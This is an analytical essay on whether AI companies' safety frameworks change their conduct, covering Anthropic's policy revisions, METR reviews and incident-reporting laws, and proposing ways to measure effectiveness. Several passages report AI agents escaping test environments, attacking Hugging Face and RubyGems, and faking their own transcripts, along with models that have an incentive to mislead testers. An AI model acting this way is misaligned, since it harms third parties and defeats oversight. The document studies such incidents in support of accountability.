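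For a company with $10 billion of annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's is about $300 million, or 11 days' revenue. If delaying a release would cost more than the likely fine, a company that cared only about money would ignore California's rule, unless it also feared bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws.

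## What AI companies have done under their frameworks

The best example of a framework changing an AI company's conduct is from May 2025, when Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4 because its policy required them. In 2026 Anthropic's executives chose to limit some releases and delay a training run, but no rule required them to. The company also dropped its general promise to pause, which it had never had to keep. There are few cases, most involve Anthropic, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

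### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Level 2, which covered all its earlier models, included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated attackers who did not work for a government. Anthropic explained when it released Opus 4 that a model needed Level 3 if it reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

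Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed Level 3, but applied it because uncertainty was enough under this rule. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, the same test results would not have obliged the company to do anything.

The policy may have influenced Anthropic even earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began preparing Level 3 protections when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous content.

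However, this is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy. It might have built the classifiers anyway, because no company wants its product to help someone make a biological weapon. Some other developers added similar classifiers, which could mean that frameworks worked at several companies or that they all took the same precaution because they faced the same danger. Anthropic also says it met the standard at a reasonable cost, so the case does not show what it would do if safeguards were very expensive.

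Anthropic had also narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. It no longer required Level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the timing makes it hard to say that the company adapted to the standard rather than changing the standard to suit itself.

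The framework changed a decision in May 2025, but the safeguards did not always work as intended. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. It then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Limited releases in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software first. The company's framework did not require this. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no threshold for cyberattacks, though it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research.

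Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the delay of Mythos among the costly steps the company has taken for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the steps on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. For example, a company short of computing power has a commercial reason to limit access to a model that is expensive to run.

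The same problem applies to Model 2 in Anthropic's August report, a model the company was using internally but had not released. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another of Mowshowitz's commentaries, discusses several possible reasons for holding it back. Not releasing a model is evidence of restraint only if the company would otherwise have released it, and outsiders rarely know the company's plans.

Anthropic and OpenAI also reported that they slowed some of their training in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The slowdown affected reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour that succeeds at practice tasks. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a company had slowed its training, but would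 find it much harder to judge whether the slowdown was sufficient.

By November Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is closer to how a framework is supposed to work, because a release has to wait for a safeguard. But the company itself decides when the filters are good enough.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

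Anthropic's framework permitted this delay but does not seem to have required it. The policy's promises to delay apply only under certain conditions involving competitors. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has said it may pause even when the policy does not require it. Amodei calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral" and describes the higher standard for the next model as a recent decision.

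The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate how long the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use the time to find better methods for the next training run.

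The table compares the delay with two other measures the group modelled. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if kept up for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
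| 60–90-day wait, if applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it recurs with every new model. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

The forecasts also measure only part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If six weeks of security work prevented someone from stealing the weights, the delay would be valuable even if it barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. An outsider would need to know what the company improved during the delay to judge its value.

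The delay may also have made little difference to Anthropic's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post that quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if such a public claim were false. Neither had evidence of the company's original schedule.

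Investors did not seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and the announcement also proposed new laws that might help or hurt Anthropic's competitors. But the price would probably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to be very expensive.

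Amodei argues that six weeks is a long delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well have been a sincere precaution. It shows what Anthropic's executives chose to do, but gives little evidence of whether the company's framework can make them stop when they would prefer to continue.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, did contain such a rule. Its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped the rule in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

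Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, especially for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

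The second reason was that US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act. Finally, the higher safety levels might have required protections that no company could build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on security for model weights, which describes the highest standard, meant to stop attacks by the most capable governments, as "currently not possible".

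Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. GovAI sees some merit in the change because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

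Others were harsher. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

The change resembles what happened at Lehman Brothers, which raised its risk limit when it wanted to take more risk. But Lehman raised limits it had already exceeded, while Anthropic says it had not yet reached the higher safety levels. Anthropic also published its reasons, so outsiders could criticise them. Still, in both cases the people the rule would have restricted had the power to change it. Because Anthropic removed the promise before it applied, nobody can know whether the company would have kept it.

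Anthropic has also been revising its policy more often. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Between its February and August risk reports, it updated two thresholds and changed its rules on redactions and reviews, and the August report lists these changes. An outsider checking the company's conduct must therefore first work out which version applied at the time, though frequent revision can be sensible when the technology changes this fast.

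OpenAI loosened its framework for a similar reason. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, did not allow the release of a model whose risk remained High after safeguards. The April 2025 version allows the release of a model with high-risk capabilities if its safeguards are sufficient. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly disclose that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

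Judgments of Anthropic's record depend heavily on which actions people count. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of the company's actions that seemed to conflict with its warnings about AI. It included dropping the promise to pause, spending heavily on automating AI research, and adopting a separate legal compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied by listing Mythos, the company's support for California's safety law, and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. He agreed that the company had made some mistakes but defended the changes to its policy as necessary for flexibility.

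Both lists are useful for judging the company's intentions but less useful for judging its framework, because most of the entries, good and bad, concern matters the framework has no rules about.

### A late report and a disputed release

Some promises are only to publish information, and these should be easier to check. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not publish its model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, until about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

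Google's defence depends on calling the release "experimental". People outside the company were already using the model, so any risks it had were present before Google published the model card. A rule that covers only "general" releases gives a company some control over when the rule applies.

A dispute about OpenAI in February 2026 also depended on wording. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required for such a model. If so, OpenAI may have broken a California law that had taken effect the month before and requires companies to follow their published frameworks.

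OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model was both rated High in cybersecurity and able to work alone over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for that long. It also said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading may fairly reflect what the framework was intended to mean, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage. But the critics were relying on the published text, and OpenAI explained the additional condition only when it released the model. A bank's exposure can be checked against a numerical limit, but this rule required judgements about what it meant and whether the model met the condition, and OpenAI made both.

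### What METR found

Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on the schedule it promised. The first appeared in February 2026 and the second, which is 186 pages long, in August. In the second report, the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version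 also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers would assume.

The reason for the low risk matters as much as the estimate. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, that protection disappears as the company develops more capable models. Anthropic's policy says that an early argument for safety may rely heavily on limited capabilities, but that developers will probably need evidence from monitoring, restrictions and tests of the model's behaviour as the danger becomes harder to rule out. METR's doubts are about this second kind of evidence, which Anthropic will need next.

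The doubts about detection recall the Nimrod safety case, since Anthropic's tests are reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed them.

METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company, and none of them altered a conclusion.

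Earlier reviews found similar weaknesses. In March, METR (2026) questioned the reasoning in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It also questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on tests it had run itself.

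Anthropic prepared revised versions of both reports, so outside review improved the documents. There is less evidence that it changed what the company did with its models, which were already in use. A few weeks after the October review, Anthropic delayed its next training run, partly to improve alignment. The review may have contributed to that decision, but Amodei did not mention METR when he explained the delay.

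Outside reviewers have gained more access to company data, but with new restrictions on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the reviewers' access to extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company was reasonably concerned that publishing it would help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and state which kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

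METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic missed the crossing when it happened. Anthropic cited this kind of ambiguity when it dropped its promise to pause.

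### The withdrawal of June 2026

No AI company appears to have withdrawn a leading model because its framework required it. But on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models off the market. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

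This was a much stronger restriction than the training delay in November, because it affected models that customers were already using and Anthropic's executives could not overrule it. As with factory inspections and audits, someone who did not earn money from the product made the decision.

It is harder to say whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic was able to restore the models within three weeks, but this does not show that they had been safe all along or that the government had fixed a danger. The government's process was much less open than the companies' frameworks. A presidential order that month had asked for a voluntary system of early government access to models, and explicitly did not require licences. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the system, according to The Information.

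A company's framework at least gives outsiders some public criteria for criticising its decisions, though in June only the company could enforce them. The government had the power to stop a model then, but it had no public criteria for doing so.

The withdrawal also makes the companies' later conduct harder to interpret. A developer that limits a release after June 2026 may be following its framework or trying to avoid another government order. Either motive could explain Anthropic's pause in general releases in November.

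### Do frameworks constrain companies?

If frameworks constrain companies, there should be cases in which a company took a step its framework required and would not have taken it otherwise. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 is the best candidate. Its policy required Level 3 safeguards when the company was unsure whether a model needed them, and the company had prepared them in time. But many companies without an effective framework might have done the same.

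An invented example shows how little such a case can prove. Suppose a company with an effective framework would add the safeguards 95 per cent of the time, and a company with an ineffective one 75 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thinks the two equally likely should, after seeing the safeguards, put the chance that the framework is effective at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.75), or about 56 per cent. Now suppose the company instead stops training for six months while its competitors continue. If companies with effective frameworks would do this half of the time and those with ineffective ones 5 per cent of the time, the chance would rise from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. Anthropic's original promise could have produced a test like this, but the company withdrew the promise before that happened.

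A more sceptical reading, which fits the cases well, is that frameworks record what companies were going to do anyway. Anthropic met a requirement that it considered manageable and removed one that might have been ruinous. Its larger sacrifices came from executives who were worried about AI and would presumably still have been worried without a framework. Berg could compare mortgages with and without a check at the same bank, but nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that has no policy.

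A sceptical reading should still allow that frameworks have some effect. Employees at a large company disagree about safety, and the cautious ones can cite a written requirement when a launch date approaches. Anthropic says that its policy made the importance of safeguards clear to a growing organisation. This is plausible and consistent with the early work on Level 3, but an internal record of a launch that waited for a safeguard would be much stronger evidence than the company's own account.

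Frameworks may also help by building up staff, tests and expectations that become useful later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is an example. It examines incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

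Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

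The prospect of an outside reader therefore led the company to find an incident that its own search had missed. No capability threshold required this, and the work with METR came partly from Anthropic's separate commitments on outside evaluators. But the company had people who could do the search, records to search and a reviewer it expected to answer to. Frameworks have also influenced governments. California, New York and the EU now require companies to publish documents much like the ones some had already written.

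Of the three readings, this one has the best support, but it is also the hardest to disprove because almost any activity can count as preparation. It also implies that the people who do the work matter more than the wording of the policy. If OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, as the Financial Times reported and the company denies, it would have lost much of what it had built under its framework without changing the framework's text.

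## How effectiveness could be measured

Serious failures at AI companies are too rare for their number to show whether safety frameworks work. Records of what companies decided, what problems their checks found and how close they came to serious failures would provide evidence much sooner. Companies publish few such records, and the new reporting laws leave out many of the events that would be most useful for measuring effectiveness.

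### Why counting disasters will not do

Suppose ten AI companies have each had a framework for three years and none has had a serious failure. That makes 30 company-years without one. If each company has a chance p of a serious failure each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n company-years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

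e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When no failures have been observed, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the annual failure rate at about three divided by the number of company-years. If ten companies go three years without a serious failure, the bound is about 10 per cent a year (the exact figure is 9.5 per cent), so the true risk could still be as high as about one failure per company per decade. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 300 company-years without a failure, or 30 years for the same ten companies.

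It takes even longer to find out whether frameworks reduce the risk. To compare companies that have a control with companies that do not, a researcher needs roughly this many company-years in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If the control cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, n is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300. With five companies in each group, the study would need to run for about 460 years.

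In practice the problem is worse, because the years are not independent. AI companies copy each other's methods and reach new capabilities at about the same time, so several might fail together. The risk also changes with each generation of models, so a failure rate from 2024 may be a poor guide to the rate in 2027.

Frequent events are much easier to study. For events that can happen several times a year, the number of company-years needed in each group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)², where r₁ and r₂ are the average numbers of events per company each year in the two groups. If a control reduces a warning sign from four occurrences a year to two, each group needs about 12 company-years, or less than two and a half years with five companies in each. But this helps only if the warning sign has the same causes as a disaster, which the injury rate at Texas City did not.

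### Delays, overrides and slow responses

Measures closer to the decision avoid some of this difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems at each stage from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping to keep its scope manageable. Banks and refineries still offer examples of what an AI company could record.

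The most direct evidence that a framework affects decisions is a launch that a company delayed or altered because a model reached a capability threshold. The record should include the original date and safeguards, the rule that applied, and what changed. If models keep reaching thresholds and every launch goes ahead as planned, the framework probably isn't affecting decisions. A company could game this measure by announcing a date it never expected to meet, or by blaming safety for a delay caused by a chip shortage. Evidence of the original plan should therefore come from documents created for other purposes, such as bookings for computing power.

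For each override, the company should record who approved it and why, whether the approver's pay or position depended on the launch, and when the permission expires. Frequent overrides count against the framework, especially if they all come from the executive who wants the product. Having no overrides is harder to interpret, because the company may be obeying its rules, its thresholds may be too high to matter, or it may have changed a threshold instead of overriding it. JPMorgan ended a breach in 2012 by changing its model, so the override log should also list every change to a threshold or test. For a few months after each change, the company could report results under both the old rule and the new one.

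Measuring response time requires three dates: when the evidence first existed, when someone responsible learned of it, and when the company reduced the danger. Slow responses to serious warnings count against the framework. A company can make its average response time look shorter by leaving out warnings that are still open. Suppose it resolved seven warnings in five days each and has left three others open for 200 days. Its average for closed cases is five days, but the average for all ten is already 63.5 days and rising. A company can also understate its response time by counting from when it learned of the evidence instead of when the evidence first existed. Anthropic found in August 2026 that its models had broken into a real computer system in January, so counting from August would leave out seven months.

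### A log of 40 release decisions

Suppose an AI company logs 40 release decisions over two years. Before each safety review, the team responsible for the model writes down what it plans to do. Afterwards, someone else records the final decision. The results below are invented.

| Plan before review | Released unchanged | Added safeguards | Delayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 24 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
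| Add safeguards | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Delay | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 11 | 3 | 40 |

The final decision differed from the plan in eight cases. It was stricter in six and looser in two. The company therefore does not always do what it had already planned.

The log is less informative about how often review makes a difference, because six out of 40 is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 30 per cent. It is also not enough evidence to conclude that decisions become stricter on balance. If changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29 per cent of the time.

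Suppose that the framework required extra safeguards or a delay in ten of the 40 cases. In four of them the team had planned these measures from the start, in four it adopted them only after review, and in two the company released the model unchanged. A compliance report would record that the company followed its rules in eight of the ten cases, but the log would show that the review can account for at most four of those eight. The log would also show that two of the six stricter decisions went beyond what the framework required. Like Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, those two are evidence that the people involved were cautious rather than that a rule bound them.

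The four cases in which the team planned safeguards from the start are hard to interpret, because the team may have wanted them anyway or may have known that reviewers would insist. If teams always anticipate the reviewers, the log will show no changes whether the framework is very effective or useless. One way to distinguish the two kinds of framework is to compare plans for models just above and just below a threshold, as Berg did with mortgage ratings.

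The log also doesn't show why a decision changed. The cause might have been a late test result or a competitor's launch between the two entries, rather than the review. To separate these effects, the company could randomly choose some minor releases to skip the full review, and log their planned and final decisions too. If 30 per cent of reviewed plans changed and only 5 per cent of the others did, about 32 decisions in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably, which is more than this log contains. The company could only do this safely for models well below its thresholds, where review probably matters least.

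Teams could make the review look more useful by writing down a looser plan than they intend to follow. An auditor could catch some of this by comparing the plans with draft announcements and customer contracts.

The 40 decisions also differ in importance. If 39 were small updates and one was a major new model, readers would learn very little from the total about the decision that mattered. The log should therefore estimate the delay and expense caused by each change. A company that accepts a one-week delay to a minor update might still refuse to delay its main product by six months. A stricter decision also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, since reviewers can ask for a safeguard that doesn't work.

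### Tests with a known answer

A company can also plant problems to see whether its process catches them. Someone outside the safety team could change a test result so that it crosses a threshold, switch off part of a safeguard in a test copy of the system, or submit a model trained to misbehave. The company then records whether reviewers noticed the problem and whether their warning reached someone who could stop the release. A false statement planted deep in the Nimrod safety case would have shown whether the independent adviser was reading it.

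When reviewers miss a planted problem, the miss is clear evidence against the process, because the people who planted it know the right answer. But a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 18 problems out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent. If they catch all 20, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for their miss rate is still about 15 per cent, by the rule of three. The test also needs some sound cases, since reviewers who reject everything will catch every planted problem.

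Managers could game the test by warning the reviewers or planting obvious mistakes. Even an honest test can include only problems that somebody has thought of, and a disaster may come from an unforeseen one.

Attacks by outsiders are less predictable, so the company should record how much access the testers had, how many hours they needed to defeat a safeguard, and whether they could defeat it again after the company repaired it. If outsiders quickly defeat a safeguard that the company has just approved, that counts against the framework. The company could make itself look better by choosing weak testers, giving them little time or publishing only the attacks that failed. Registering every test publicly before it began would make this harder. Outsiders should also collect some of the evidence themselves, whereas METR's October review relied on Anthropic's own report.

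AI models may also make effectiveness harder to measure. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

Forecasts test the company's judgement. Before each release, staff could estimate the chance of something that they will be able to check within months, such as outsiders finding a reliable way around the safeguards within 90 days. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

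Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose staff give each of ten releases a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will get around its safeguards, and outsiders do so in four of them. The score is (4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.33. Staff would have scored 0.25 by answering 50 per cent every time. If 10 per cent had been right, outsiders would get around the safeguards in four or more of ten releases only about 1 per cent of the time, so the staff were probably overconfident.

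If staff forecast common events poorly, that would be a good reason to doubt them when they say the risk of a catastrophe is low. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that they are right about catastrophes, because someone can be good at predicting common events and bad at predicting unprecedented ones. Staff could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions or wording them vaguely, so an outsider should choose the questions and judge the outcomes.

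### Near misses, and what aviation did about them

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious failure but did not. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents were involved, of which 700 joined the attack. The attack did limited harm to Hugging Face, but the same loss of control could have done much more with a more capable model or a more important target.

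Aviation has a long-standing system for learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

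The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report problems to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes their names and circulates warnings. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

AI regulators could copy much of this. LawAI suggests a similar "safe harbor" for AI companies that report incidents, or a milder version in which EU regulators would treat a company as acting in good faith if it reports everything. It also wants California to be able to send developers with the same weakness a confidential alert, the kind of warning TWA's pilots needed.

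The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) says incident reporting contributed to major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. This is plausible, but aircraft, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much was due to reporting. Decades of near-miss reporting in aviation also did not prevent the two 737 MAX crashes.

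The number of near misses a company reports is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a company has 40 near misses one year and reports a quarter of them. The next year it has 30 and reports half. Near misses have fallen by 25 per cent, but reports have risen from 10 to 15. If regulators treat the rise as a bad sign, the company can easily improve its figures by reporting less. The evidence against a framework is stronger if the same kind of near miss recurs after the company says it has fixed the cause, or if outsiders keep finding events that the company missed.

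AI companies can estimate how many near misses they have failed to detect, because they can store detailed records of what their models do. Suppose two teams search the same records independently. One finds 12 near misses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's near misses, so it probably found about half of all near misses. Since it found 10, the total is probably about 20. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about four undetected. The true number will be higher if both teams overlook the same kinds of near miss, or if the records are false. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents successfully faked their own transcripts.

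Other parts of the aviation system would not transfer so well. Removing the name from a report hides a pilot's identity, but it would do little to hide a company's, because there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Airlines also make millions of similar flights, so a dangerous situation often produces several near misses before it kills anyone. AI models change within months, and a new kind of failure might cause serious harm without any near misses first.

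### What the reporting laws will yield

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly outside audits. The table shows what researchers and governments might learn from these two laws and from those in New York and the EU.

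| Record | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| California incident reports, due within 15 days | State officials; the public gets yearly anonymised totals | Reports since January 2026, totals from 2027 |
| California summaries of risks from internal use | State officials | Normally every three months |
| California whistleblower disclosures | State officials; the public gets a yearly anonymised report | Public reports from 2027 |
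| New York incident reports, due within 72 hours | State officials | From January 2027 |
| Illinois audits | State officials; the public gets a redacted copy and a summary | Audit duty from January 2028 |
| EU reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Duty since August 2025 |

California's public totals may include very few incidents. LawAI points out that three of the law's four incident categories apply only after physical harm has occurred. For example, a company has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard for a company to judge.

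According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Incidents can therefore occur even when no mandatory reports are filed.

The individual reports would be more informative than the totals, but the law exempts them from public records requests, according to its text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The reports can also be very short, and the law doesn't require a follow-up. The summaries of internal risks cover only the assessments that a company chooses to carry out, so a company can report less to the state by doing fewer assessments. As a partial check, members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

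The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but this may mean only physical property. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, though it is unclear whether near misses count. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It did not report an earlier one, from May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If a company can treat two similar incidents this differently, fewer reports are weak evidence that incidents have become rarer.

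Illinois's audits may prove more useful. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must describe every deviation from the law, and that the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the company hires the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. And because the audit tests compliance with the law, a company could pass with a vague framework that rarely requires it to do anything.

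Better data would require changes to these laws. LawAI recommends that California require companies to report observable events whether or not they cause harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. It also recommends requiring companies to report near misses and to look for incidents. The duty to look is essential for measurement because without it, the company that looks least will report the fewest incidents. Matias and Zhang add that there are no common standards for describing AI incidents, so even honest reports may not be comparable.

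In November 2026 California's government recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

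### Comparing a handful of companies

The laws start at different times, but this is of limited use for a difference-in-differences study because the leading developers sell their models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, no similar group of American developers will be outside the law to serve as a comparison. A study that only compared the years before and after could not separate the audits' effect from other changes in the industry.

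Companies that grow large enough to come under the law later are more promising for measuring its effect. Illinois applies its audit rule to a developer 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is after the start of 2028, so companies will come under the rule at different times. But a fast-growing company may be changing in many other ways when it qualifies, and it can anticipate the deadline.

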